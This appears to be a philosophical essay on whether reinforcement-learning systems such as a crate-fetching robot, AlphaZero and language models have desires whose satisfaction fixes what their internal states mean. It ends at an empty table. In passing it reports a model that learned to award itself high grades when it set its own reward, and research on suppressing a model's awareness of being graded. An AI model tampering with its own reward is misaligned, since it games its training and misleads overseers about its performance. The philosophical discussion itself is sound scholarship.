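Philosophers usually test historical theories on Swampman, a perfect replica of a living adult formed by accident in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the replica would not immediately be an agent. Suppose, similarly, that a faulty disk happens to write a file with exactly the trained robot's weights, and someone loads the file into an identical body. The new robot goes to the lit room as reliably as the original. On a historical theory it has no desires, so success semantics can't be used to determine what its L is about. A dispositional theory gives its L the same meaning as the original's.

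*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post written with AI safety in mind, treats this as a choice between two notions of optimization. A thing can be optimized historically, by a process that made it good at something, or structurally, by being good at it however it came about. The post would mostly accept denying Swampman any thoughts that refer, because the example needs "a thermodynamic miracle" that seems unimportant for AI safety. That is fair for exact weights, since even a tiny network with 100 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has about 10⁴⁸¹ possible settings. But the same behaviour can arise by chance much more easily. There are only four ways to assign one of two doors to each of two lights, so if a random network is equally likely to have any of them, it has a one in four chance of doing just what the trained robot does.

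The historical theorist can point to cases where damage to the weights sends a robot to the dark room every time. The trained robot then seems to be failing, whereas its chance duplicate never had anything to fail at. A theory based only on present dispositions seems to imply that both robots have come to want the dark room. Against historical theories, *Functions and mental representation* argues that genetic engineering could produce human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the sense that some of these theories require, and that it would be wrong to deny them representations. This argument counts more against theories based on evolution than against those based on learning, because such a person, unlike a frozen duplicate, would begin to learn at once.

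Ordinary deployment raises a milder version of the puzzle. A released model usually runs on a different machine from the one that trained it, and the copy on that machine has never received a reward. Historical theorists can say that the copy has its weights because the original received rewards for what those weights did, just as a chick has its wings because of what wings did for its ancestors. This reply assumes that a copy can inherit the original's history.

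### A copy trained by imitation

Suppose the developers record thousands of the trained robot's choices and use them to train a second network by supervised learning, with "light on the left, go left" as a correct answer. The second network never has a counter. Butlin denies that copies of this kind are agents, however well they match the original. In a sense, the copy behaves as it does because the behaviour has instrumental value, since that value explains why the original behaved the same way. But instrumental value affected only the source of the copy's training data and played no part in the training itself. Butlin calls talk of instrumental value in the copy "merely an interpretative gloss".

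If the copy's own feedback fixes its goal, its goal is to match the original, and its L is true if and only if the original would have gone left. On the day of the empty room the original does go left, so the copy's L is true, whether or not the original's is. The copy could be wrong only by copying badly. This seems too generous, because the copy has just walked into an empty room.

Perhaps the copy inherits the original's goal instead. But if a history can pass through a duplicated file, it isn't obvious why it can't pass through a list of recorded choices, since in both cases the new robot goes left because going left earned the old one a reward. Butlin would have to answer that the weights in the file are themselves the product of the right kind of learning. That difference is real, but it makes the robot's mind depend on how the engineers chose to transfer its behaviour. His verdict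 also doesn't independently support his theory, because it relies on his claim that agency depends on history. A dispositional theorist would say that a perfect copy has the same wants as the original, if the original has any.

### Same behaviour, different rewards

Different training can produce the same result, as it did for Wiewiora's two learners, only one of which received extra rewards for entering state B. If a system wants whatever reinforced its actions, the learner that received the extra rewards wants to be in B and the other does not. That is hard to believe, because both pass through B in the same way on their way to the same place.

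Butlin's amendment ties goals to cumulative reward over an episode. The shaping rewards cancel out between A and C, so neither learner gains anything over a complete episode by being in B. Under the amendment, both therefore have the goal of reaching C.

It doesn't help with the two crate robots, one trained with a plate and the other with a light sensor. They could have the same weights and have received the same rewards at the same moments, but crates caused one robot's rewards and lights caused the other's. A historical theory that attends to causes gives them different desires, so on the day of the empty room one has a false belief and the other a true one. This need not be absurd, since a forged banknote can match a genuine one exactly and still be a forgery because of where it came from. But the distinction is useful for banknotes, and for robots its use is in predicting how they would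 change if training resumed with crates and lights apart. The plate would teach one robot to ignore the light, and the sensor would teach the other to keep following it. The distinction doesn't help predict what the robots will do while their weights stay frozen.

### A short course of reward

Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict text is an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect what it reads next. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it never learned to choose words for that effect. Later reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT, can teach it to do so. On Butlin's view, agency comes in degrees, so a model trained briefly with reward after an enormous amount of text would be an agent only to the extent that the reward explains what it writes.

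It is harder to accept that content comes in degrees, because a belief cannot very well be nine-tenths about documents and one-tenth about ratings. Suppose prediction training gave the model a state that makes it write "Paris" when prompted for the capital of France. By the standard of that training, the state succeeds if "Paris" is the next word in the document, but by the standard of the later feedback, it succeeds if people rate the answer highly.

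Dretske's account would require reward to have recruited the state, as conditioning recruited the rat's C. But the state was already linked to the word "Paris" before reward training, and perhaps nobody asked about France during that training. Success semantics requires only the desire to have a history of reward. Suppose reward training left the model with a desire to answer questions correctly. That desire can combine with any state the model already had, so the state about Paris is true if and only if Paris is the capital of France, even if no reward ever bore on it. This is a considerable advantage of explaining beliefs through desires. But if the training left a desire for answers that raters approve of, the same state would be true if and only if the raters approve of "Paris". A short period of reward training may also have changed only the model's style, without leaving a new desire.

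### What evolution rewarded

Natural selection shaped a living person almost entirely by acting on her ancestors. She gets no signal from it when she eats a cookie, yet she has desires. So a process that has ended by the time an agent acts can leave the agent with desires, and the absence of a counter in deployment does not by itself show that training left the robot without them.

The comparison also gives a reason to doubt that the robot ever desired reward. If people wanted what selection favoured, the woman's belief that there are cookies in the cupboard would be true only if going there helped her to leave more descendants. Once she was past having children and had no relatives to help, almost everything she believed would be false. Nobody thinks this happens to people, and the same reasoning applies to the crate robot without its counter. Papineau's chocolate example and Turner's argument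 about selection support the same conclusion.

Butlin draws a detailed analogy between natural selection and learning. Selection changes which traits are common in a population, as learning changes a system's weights, and the number of offspring serves as feedback. He admits that the analogy is imperfect. An important difference here is that people keep learning from reward all their lives, so their desires have a recent history of learning as well as an evolutionary one. A frozen network is more like an animal that has only its instincts.

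Even so, evolutionary history is a poor guide to exactly what the woman wants. Sweet foods helped her ancestors because they contained energy, which played the role that the crate plays when the counter has a pressure plate. Yet many people choose sweeteners that have the taste but hardly any of the energy, and are glad to avoid it. Whatever selection favoured, we conclude that they want the taste because they choose it when it is separated from the energy. In the same test, the robot follows the light. If that shows a desire for the light, something in the robot must play the role that a taste for sweetness plays in her.

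## Value functions, critics and reward models as desires

When the woman picks a drink with sweetener in it, her taste for sweetness is part of what makes her pick it. The robot's developers can look for something that does the same work in the robot. They have an advantage over anyone who studies people, because they built the parts that handle reward and know which of them they left in the finished machine. There are four kinds of part to consider, though few systems have all of them:

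- Action values. A Q-learner cannot choose without its estimates of the return from each action, so it keeps them after training.
- A critic. The policy that a critic helps to train, called the actor, does not usually consult it when acting, so developers usually drop the critic before deployment.
- A reward model. It lies outside the policy and normally stays behind, unless the developers also use it to pick the best of several answers.
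- A value network used in search. A program such as AlphaZero needs this network's estimates of future positions for every move, so the network stays.

A released language model normally consists of the policy alone. If the model has anything like a value function, that function developed inside the policy during training.

### How values change

The rule that raised the can robot's estimate for recharging belongs to a family called temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction by comparing it with a later one instead of waiting for the outcome. Most critics learn this way. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas compares this to weather forecasting. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday she puts it at 60%. She can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday.

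For a situation s with an estimated value V(s), followed by a reward r and a new situation s′, the rule is

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, which measures how much better things went than V(s) predicted. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much of the error the system corrects in each update, and γ is again the discount.

Take the mouse that de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, uses as an example. It hears a sound and then receives some cheese, which counts as a reward of 1. The sound starts with a value of 0, and nothing of value follows the cheese, so V(s′) is 0 as well. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the sound after each of the first two trials is:

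- 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.1
- 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.1) = 0.19

The error shrinks as the value approaches 1, and the value passes 0.9 on the twenty-second trial. If a light comes on before the sound in the third trial, the light gets a value of 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019 (ignoring the discount), although the light itself brings no cheese.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows this prediction error. Several philosophers have since tried to explain what desires are in terms of reinforcement learning.

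### A chance and a worth in one number

Suppose that cheese follows the sound only nine times in ten. The value of the sound then settles around 0.9. Suppose that a double portion, worth 2, follows a different sound with a chance of 0.45. The value of that sound settles around 0.9 too:

0.9 × 1 = 0.45 × 2 = 0.9

How likely the mouse is to get the cheese seems to be a matter of belief, and how much the cheese is worth seems to be a matter of desire. The value is only the product of the two, so neither the mouse nor anyone else could tell from it alone whether it represents a good chance of a small portion or a poor chance of a large one.

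Success semantics requires a desire that can vary while the belief stays the same, and a value doesn't provide one. If the value of the second sound falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the double portion may have become half as likely, or it may now count for half as much. On average, the value falls by the same steps in both cases. A Q-learner that stores only values has no state that would change in one case but not the other.

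Perhaps a whole set of values could separate the beliefs and desires that a single value combines. Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" shows how to infer from people's choices among gambles both how strongly they believe things and how much they want them. But his method requires preferences among many gambles on the same outcomes at different odds. A Q-learner choosing between two doors has a value estimate for each door in each situation it has met, and has no preferences about the other gambles the method needs.

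Other systems, called model-based, learn to predict what each action leads to and separately learn how much reward each outcome brings. To choose an action, they weight each possible outcome's reward by its probability. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, analyse the control of action in this way, as maximizing expected reward in light of a predictive model of the world.

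Suppose a crate robot has a 0.9 chance of finding one crate behind the left door and a 0.45 chance of finding two behind the right door. If each crate counts as 1, both doors have a value of 0.9. The developers then limit the counter to 1 per visit, so a second crate adds nothing. A Q-learner keeps valuing the right door at 0.9 until it has gone there and earned less than it predicted. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate after ten more visits is still about 0.61 on average, and it continues to fall towards 0.45. A model-based robot needs only the new reward for a room with two crates. It multiplies 0.45 by 1 and immediately prefers the left door. Its predictions about where the crates are have not changed, so its stored rewards can vary while its beliefs stay the same.

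Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour in animals. As Haas describes it, habits depend on an action's past results, while the goal-directed system looks ahead, like a chess player considering her next three moves. Animals also have innate responses that hardly change with experience. For example, chickens will peck hundreds of times at a feeder that never dispenses any seed. Ramsey's chicken did learn from its unpleasant experiences, but nothing Ramsey wrote about it suggests more than a habit.

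### Desire as readiness to learn

Philosophers who identify desires with states of the brain's reward system disagree about whether to look for them in rewards or in predictions of reward. Timothy Schroeder set out the reward theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, which means being organized so that representing it contributes to a learning signal. In people, that signal is a release of dopamine.

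Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He sees his partner approach and takes a matching step back, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then he wanted the smile or something it signified, such as approval. The signal lasts only a moment, but people keep their desires while they sleep, so Schroeder identifies the desire with the lasting arrangement that produces such signals. Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb, which exists whether or not it is switched on.

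The theory has two main rivals. The first identifies desires with dispositions to act. Against this view, Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man doesn't seem to want the radios on. The second rival identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure. Against this view, Tan's *Can machines have desires?* cites a study of heroin addicts in hospital who pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get a dose of morphine. They did this for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which gave them no pleasure and they rated as worthless, but they would not do it for salt water.

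Tan argues that a machine can have desires under the reward theory, which does not require a body or consciousness. Tan's example is a machine that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart one way or the other. A critic estimates the reward to expect from each push, and an actor favours the push with the higher estimate. The difference between the estimate and the reward that follows gives the machine a learning signal, which the critic uses to correct its estimate.

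Tan also has to show that the machine represents anything at all, and uses Nicholas Shea's account of content to do so. As Tan presents it, the account has three requirements. The system must reliably produce some outcome in varying conditions, a process such as learning from feedback must have made it do so, and it must succeed by exploiting a correlation between its internal states and the world. The machine keeps the pole up whichever way it tips, and it learned to do so from feedback. Its prediction error tracks the difference between expected and actual reward.

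Even if Tan is right about all this, the prediction error is about a difference between two amounts of reward, while success semantics needs a state about something like the pole's being upright. Tan's machine is also unusual because its actor uses the critic's estimates whenever it chooses a push. In most actor-critic systems, the critic affects the actor only by changing the actor's weights during training.

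Deployment raises a more general problem for the theory. If a desire is a readiness to produce a learning signal, then a system that can no longer produce one has no desires. A sleeping person can still have desires on this theory, because their reward system still works, but the deployed crate robot cannot, because its developers have removed its counter and learning algorithm.

A defender could reply that the learning machinery is only the usual sign of desire, and that the robot still has whatever makes an animal act. But the case for identifying desire with the reward system rests on the fact that this system drives action as well as learning in animals. Tan points out that severe Parkinson's disease, which destroys the system's dopamine cells, can leave patients paralysed. The robot, by contrast, keeps walking through doors after the developers remove its learning signal. It may then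 be like Quinn's man with the radios, who acts without wanting anything. If so, success semantics has no desire to use in interpreting L.

The theory also presupposes content, since Juan must already be able to represent his partner's approval in order to want it. Schroeder holds that desires get their contents from the same capacities that supply the contents of perceptions and beliefs, and Pober agrees. But success semantics is supposed to use desires to explain what beliefs are about, so it can't rely on desires that get their contents from those capacities. One way out is to let something like Dretske's indicators supply the simplest contents and use success semantics only for the rest. A robot whose only sense registers light could then desire light but not crates.

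### Expected reward

Schroeder's theory ties desire to the reward someone actually receives. Pober argues that desire should instead be tied to the reward system's predictions of reward. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but she tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the bar.

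Pober describes how Arpaly and Schroeder could answer. Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed that the bar would provide it. Pober finds these accounts strained, but his main argument is about timing. A desire has to move someone to act before she gets what she wants. In a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials the learning signal came when they received the juice. Once they had learned the task, it came when the light blinked and no longer when they got the juice. The response to the juice comes too late to explain why a monkey presses the lever, but the prediction comes early enough.

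Pober concludes that to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding, in the special way that the reward system expects things. This is close to what engineers mean by a value function, so his theory suits a Q-learner better than Schroeder's does. But Pober identifies the lasting desire with a readiness to treat cues, such as the blinking light, as the basis for a learning signal. A Q-learner whose weights are frozen after deployment keeps its expectations but loses this readiness. Pober built his theory for brains with working reward systems, where the two go together, and it doesn't settle which matters more when a system has only one.

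Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the idea that desires are predictions, arguing that predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. Pober replies using Nanay's distinction between what a state represents and how the agent uses it. For example, someone can both believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and want it to be. Both states represent sun in Boston. If the morning is grey, she should give up the belief, but the desire would give her a reason to make it sunny if she had a machine that could. A prediction can therefore serve as a desire if the system uses it as one.

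This reply applies to reward models. A reward model's output is accurate or inaccurate, like a belief. But when a program uses that output to choose which of several answers to return, the output works more like a preference.

But Pober's desires are hard to use in success semantics. On his theory, a monkey's desire for juice partly consists in taking the light as a sign of juice. To find out what the monkey's response to the light is about, in success semantics, we look at what would satisfy the desire behind the lever press. But that desire already includes the response we are trying to interpret. Pober's desires therefore violate the requirement that something other than the belief fix what a desire is for. This is no fault in his theory, which isn't meant to explain what beliefs are about.

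Addiction shows that the dispute is partly about how to divide a single number between desire and prediction. Drugs make the reward system persistently overestimate the reward they will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that the extra motivation comes from this faulty prediction, not from the addict's desires, which makes the addict less blameworthy. Pober counts the extra motivation as desire. On his view their argument for reduced blame fails, though he allows that there may be others. If the drug delivers a reward of 0.45 and the system expects 0.9, the 0.9 is consistent with saying either that the addict wants the drug more than it is worth or that he expects too much from it.

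Haas's theory of desire also covers things people want as means to an end, which Schroeder's leaves out. On her view, to desire something is to assign reward or expected value to it, at a level below conscious thought. Someone who wants coffee for its own sake assigns reward to drinking it and expected value to grinding the beans, which is worth doing only because it leads to coffee. But the value of grinding the beans depends on the expectation that coffee will follow, so it can't help determine what that expectation is about. Haas also thinks the notions of reward and expected value may eventually replace the notion of desire. Success semantics could do without the word "desire", but it would still need something that the world can satisfy.

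### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx starts from what he calls the puzzle of reward. In the standard theory, the same number is both the signal that drives learning and what the agent is trying to get. He doubts that anything in people can play both roles, and he rejects two views on which something does.

He calls one of them nativism. It identifies reward with the signals that people innately get from things like rich food, sex and injury. He has two objections:

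- Love and science would matter to people only as ways of setting off these signals.
- The best life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal directly. Yet people regard behaviour of this sort, such as compulsive scrolling on a phone, as a problem, and can resist it when they reflect.

On the goal-based view, reward is the achievement of goals that people have acquired, such as proving a famous conjecture in mathematics or seeing their children flourish. He objects to this as well:

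- Acquiring a new ultimate goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs something to aim at, which is what an ultimate goal was supposed to provide.
- Proving a conjecture plays a very different role in someone's life from taking in calories, so it is odd to treat both as the same kind of signal.

A defender of acquired goals could say that each new goal grew out of an earlier one. But the series would have to start somewhere, presumably with innate rewards, in which case nativism would be right about the starting point.

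De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, treats reward signals as evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to increase. He compares this to vision, in which the brain uses the signal from the retina to work out how far away a tree is, but represents the distance and not the signal. On this view, artificially produced reward resembles an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. Other evidence can also change the estimate. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, though she has received no new reward signal.

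In the formal version, a hidden parameter determines how valuable each situation is, and the agent updates its beliefs about this parameter whenever it observes a reward. Suppose a crate robot of this kind considers only two hypotheses, that crates are valuable and that lit rooms are, and gives each a probability of 0.5. During training every visit to the lit room brings a reward of 1, as both hypotheses predict, so the probabilities never change. The robot then puts the value of an empty lit room at

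0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

and gives the same value to a dark room with a crate in it. Suppose the robot later enters an empty lit room and gets no reward. If both hypotheses allow that the counter errs one time in ten, the probability that crates are valuable rises to 0.9.

Under evidentialism, value functions count as beliefs, whereas Pober counts them as desires. Their estimates can be accurate or inaccurate, and the agent's desire is always the same, because de Font-Reaulx holds that every motivation aims at basic value. Such an agent resembles Papineau's imagined beings, who want only to maximize their genetic legacy. Success semantics can interpret the agent's beliefs if it has many that combine in different ways, but L by itself would mean only that going left brings the most basic value.

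It also matters what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that strengthens motivation in proportion to its size, and he denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. He imagines Kurt, who tries to achieve as much holiness as he can. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. That may be enough for psychology, but not for success semantics. If Kurt wants only holiness and nothing is holy, none of his actions satisfies his desire, so every belief he acts on counts as false, including his belief that the chapel is at the end of the road. The robot that wanted a missing counter to go up was in the same position.

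De Font-Reaulx describes people and other animals, but he also concludes that a rational AI agent of this kind would not tamper with its reward, because it would be deliberately giving itself misleading evidence. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to produce such an agent. He shows that temporal-difference learning finds the right values if the reward signal is right on average, but not if it is systematically misleading, as when sugar is the signal but healthy eating is what matters. In the experiment by Africa and Ting, the model that set its own reward for summaries learned to give itself high grades and showed no sign of discounting them.

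### Different ways to the same outcome

A state can control what a system does without being about anything. The heart makes blood carry oxygen around the body, but it would be strange to say that the heart represents a command to do so. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) calls such a state a trigger and asks what distinguishes it from a state that represents an outcome to bring about. She notes that Rusanen and colleagues think philosophers still lack an account of rewards and values as representations.

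She answers that a state which directs action is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. Saying that the intention represents getting the ingredient helps explain how they would manage it in so many different circumstances. A heart can move blood only by contracting, so a simple causal explanation is enough. The different behaviours need not actually occur. A state that always made a monkey grasp things in the same way would meet this condition if it would produce a different grasp after the monkey had lost a finger.

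Ward also requires that the state contribute specifically to its outcome, so that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Brain states that maintain balance help someone throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they help just as much with many other actions.

Her examples are mostly of living things, but her test also distinguishes between parts of trained systems. In the crate robot, the estimated return for going left is a trigger, because all it can do is make the robot go left. If we call it a desire anyway, it can only be a desire to go left. This desire is satisfied whenever the robot goes left, so L is true every day, whatever is behind the doors.

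All the action values together pass the test, since they might bring the robot to the lit room by quite different routes from different starting points. But the collection also contains everything that could count as the robot's beliefs, and success semantics requires a desire that can be separated from L. A policy without any values could also reach the room by many routes, and it would have the same problem.

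Once developers discard a critic, it cannot direct the system's actions. Even during training, a critic influences how the actor will tend to act in future, not its current action. But if the actor takes the critic's estimates as input, as in Tan's machine, each estimate makes one push more likely and so is a trigger, like an action value.

A reward model is a better candidate for a desire when a program uses it to choose among answers. Suppose it scores short answers highly. Whatever drafts the language model writes, the program returns a short one, even though this means choosing entirely different texts on different occasions. The reward model's preference for brevity therefore passes Ward's test, and a short answer would satisfy that preference. But the preference belongs to the whole system. The language model writes the same drafts whether or not anything ranks them afterwards, so its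 beliefs can't be combining with that preference when it writes.

With search, a system can attach a value to a situation, such as being in the room with the crate, and use its predictions to find the action that leads there. The same value can then make the robot go left, go right or break down a door. Small changes in which rooms have high values change which room the robot ends up in. By Ward's test, a value that guides search in this way can represent an outcome to bring about.

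One might object that behaviours can be divided as finely as one likes. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 count as different behaviours, a heart passes the test too. Ward suggests two replies but regards neither as complete. Which differences count may depend on what we are trying to explain, or behaviours may count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. The second reply suits the Q-learner, because the part that picks its action distinguishes only left from right. The estimate for going left therefore remains a trigger even if the robot's gait varies.

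Butlin (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, but that those which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something more, which one may reasonably call acting for reasons. On the account in his earlier paper, a system could have a goal without representing it internally. A searching system predicts an outcome and evaluates it before acting, so it has a state that could represent the goal and help cause the action.

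It doesn't follow that the values themselves are the desires. In AlphaZero, a high value for a position is a reason to move there only because it predicts a win. If a win counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0, a value of 0.8 means an 80% chance of winning. The value then looks like a belief about the position, and the desire is the fixed preference for winning. But if a draw counts as 0 and a loss as −1, the value is ambiguous again. A value of 0.8 could mean an 80% chance of a win and a 20% chance of a draw, or a 90% chance of a win and a 10% chance of a loss.

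A model-based crate robot avoids this by storing a reward for each outcome separately from its predictions. The robot uses the stored reward when it chooses a door, and the reward can change while the predictions stay the same. The reward has an object, but it sets no threshold between enough and too little unless someone adds one. Ward's test doesn't require that the goal ever change. She disagrees here with Carolyn Price, who holds that a system that always steers an animal back to its birthplace doesn't need to represent that goal, because its movements always have the same function.

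In such a robot, L is a prediction about the crate if the stored reward is for crates, and about the light if it is for lit rooms. Developers who wrote the model by hand could look up which it was. But when a network learns its own model, the high-reward outcome is represented only by a pattern of activity, and in training that pattern always arose in lit rooms containing crates. To find out what the robot wants, we would therefore have to find out what that pattern stands for.

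The developers can at least test this in a way that a bare policy doesn't allow, by comparing the rewards the network predicts for a picture of an empty lit room and a picture of a dark room with a crate. If the empty lit room scores 0.95 and the crate in the dark scores 0.1, that is good evidence that the robot wants the light. Neither picture resembles anything in training, so the numbers may reflect an accident of how the network generalizes. But the same accident would direct the robot in such a room, and success semantics is about what moves the agent when it acts.

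In a language model without a value function, critic or reward model, researchers would have to find something inside the policy that does the same job. A quantity that rises when things are going well might be a by-product that influences nothing, so they would have to change it and see whether the model then pursued a different outcome, and did so by different means in different situations. Anthropic suppressed a model's internal signs of expecting to be graded, but this doesn't meet that standard because it changed something closer to a belief than a desire.

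## The designer's intention behind the reward

If the robot doesn't have the desire that success semantics requires, its designers may have it. Perhaps a reward function encodes what its designers want, and a system's actions succeed when they bring that about. On this view, L means that the crate is on the left, because the crate robot's developers wanted the crate.

### Maps, gauges and vending machines

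A blue line on a map stands for a river because mapmakers and their readers treat it that way. The needle of a fuel gauge means "empty" when it points to E because the manufacturer connected it to the tank and printed the letter there. If the needle sticks, the gauge is wrong, although it has no beliefs. Philosophers call this content derived, because a thing has it only if someone else intends or interprets it that way. Original content doesn't depend on anyone else in this way. The usual example is a person's own thoughts, such as the belief that there are cookies in the cupboard.

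On this proposal, L has its content the same way the needle does. Some philosophers think artefacts can have only this kind of content. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) recalls offering Jerry Fodor the example of a vending machine that accepts a fake coin. Fodor dismissed the example as irrelevant, agreeing with John Searle that such machines have only derived content.

Dennett thinks the line between the two kinds of content isn't sharp, and he illustrates this with a vending machine. The machine was built in the United States and goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Someone then ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa also puts it into Q because the coin has the same size, weight and metal. In the United States, going into Q for a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake. But if a Panamanian company chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas,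 Q now seems to mean a quarter-balboa, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Going into Q for a US quarter would then be the mistake.

It is easy to accept that a vending machine's states have only derived content, so Dennett turns to a more complicated artefact. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule while a robot protects it. The robot will have to find energy, avoid danger, deal with other robots and make plans you can't foresee, some of which may turn out badly for you. Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived content must say that all the robot's states get their content from your purpose. But biologists describe organisms in much the same way, as machines that protect genes, so Dennett argues that if the robot's content is derived, ours is too.

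A critic can reply that you had a purpose to lend the robot, whereas natural selection has no purposes to lend. That is a real difference, and Dennett doesn't claim that evolution has a mind. But his example still supports a weaker conclusion, that being built for someone else's purposes doesn't prevent a system from having thoughts of its own. So we can't rule out that L is the robot's own belief just because engineers built it. Nor can we assume that the engineers' purpose determines what L is about, since our genes' "purpose" doesn't determine what we want.

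### What the developers' wish would settle

The proposal avoids several difficulties that ruled out treating reward itself as the desire. The developers' wish has a satisfaction condition, which is met if the robot finds the crate. They still have this wish after they remove the counter. It doesn't matter whether the counter used a pressure plate or a light sensor, because the developers wanted the robot to find the crate in either case.

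Above all, the proposal explains why the robot seems to be wrong on the day the room is empty. The developers don't get what they wanted that day, so L is false. Strictly, L means only that going left leads to the crate, unless the developers also want L to do something else, such as ring the porter's bell.

The proposal also meets the requirement that something other than the robot's beliefs fix the content of the desire, because the developers' wish gets its content from their own minds. But the wish doesn't affect the robot when it acts. Suppose that while the robot is walking left, the developers decide they would rather it checked the lamp in the lit room. L changes from false to true, but the robot takes the same path. We could avoid this by counting only what the developers wanted during training. But then L would still be about crates even if everyone used the robot to check lamps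 for the next ten years, and Dennett's vending machine example suggests that later use matters too.

*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post on AI alignment, distinguishes a goal as a state that a system aims at from a goal as a standard of success, and adds that philosophers and economists usually treat a desire as both. The developers' wish is a standard of success for the robot, but success semantics also needs something that the robot aims at.

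### The written reward as evidence

Designers can write down a reward that differs from what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot called Rob to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. Then Rob comes to some lava. Its terrain classifier was not trained on lava, so the classifier's output is meaningless and the reward for crossing lava is arbitrary. Rob may drive straight in.

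Their solution is for Rob to treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. They compare this to the way we interpret speakers. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually means that not all of them are, because otherwise she would have said "all". Likewise, Rob should ask what Alice probably wanted, given that she wrote this reward with those surroundings in mind. The model assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training:

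P(written reward, given the true one) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how much the designer would value the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β is how good the robot assumes she is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability that each candidate reward is the true one.

Applied to the crate robot, suppose that the developers might want crates, lit rooms or dark rooms, with a probability of 1/3 each, and that they could have installed a counter for entering the lit room or one for entering the dark room. In training, the crate is always in the lit room. The lit-room counter therefore produces behaviour worth 1 to developers who want crates or light, and 0 to those who want darkness. For the dark-room counter, the values are the other way round. With β at 2, the probability that they would install the lit-room counter is

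- if they want crates or light: e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88
- if they want darkness: 1/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.12

Once the robot learns that the designers did install it, the probabilities are about 0.47 for crates, 0.47 for light and 0.06 for darkness. Raising β to 5 makes darkness almost impossible, but crates and light remain equally likely however much the robot trusts its designers, so it can't tell which of the two they wanted.

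Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar case in a simulated world. Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but afterwards lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava. A robot that inferred what the designer might have wanted, and chose the path with the best worst-case result across those possibilities, went to a target that both sensors recognized. This method usually kept the robot out of lava even when the designer had not considered that it might exist. It worked less well when the written reward depended on a terrain classifier. A robot this cautious would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

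This work supports part of the proposal, because it treats the designer's wish as the standard that the written reward may fail to meet. But Alice never thought about lava, so saying that she intended Rob to avoid it means that she would have wanted him to if someone had asked her. The answer is obvious for lava, but Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that designers often don't fully understand their own preferences. A designer may reward a self-driving car for arriving and penalize it for crashing, and realize that she doesn't want it to drive along the shoulder only when it does. If the crate robot's developers have never considered whether an empty crate would do, it may be neither true nor false that the robot succeeds when it finds one.

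### Rewards that are meant to differ

Designers also deliberately choose rewards that differ from their own goals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish an agent's reward from its fitness, the standard by which an outside observer judges the agent. In one experiment, a small grid had food in one corner and water in another, and the agent's fitness rose by 1 at every step when it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't directly raise its fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty.

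They tried 3,240 reward functions. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry, which copies the standard, worked very poorly. The best function gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, an extra penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Much larger penalties for thirst also did badly, since an agent that put too much weight on drinking didn't eat often enough.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put the question directly: should an agent's goals be the same as its designer's? They argue that for agents with limited abilities the answer is often no. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors and could see a worm only when it was on the same square. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. The results were:

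| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
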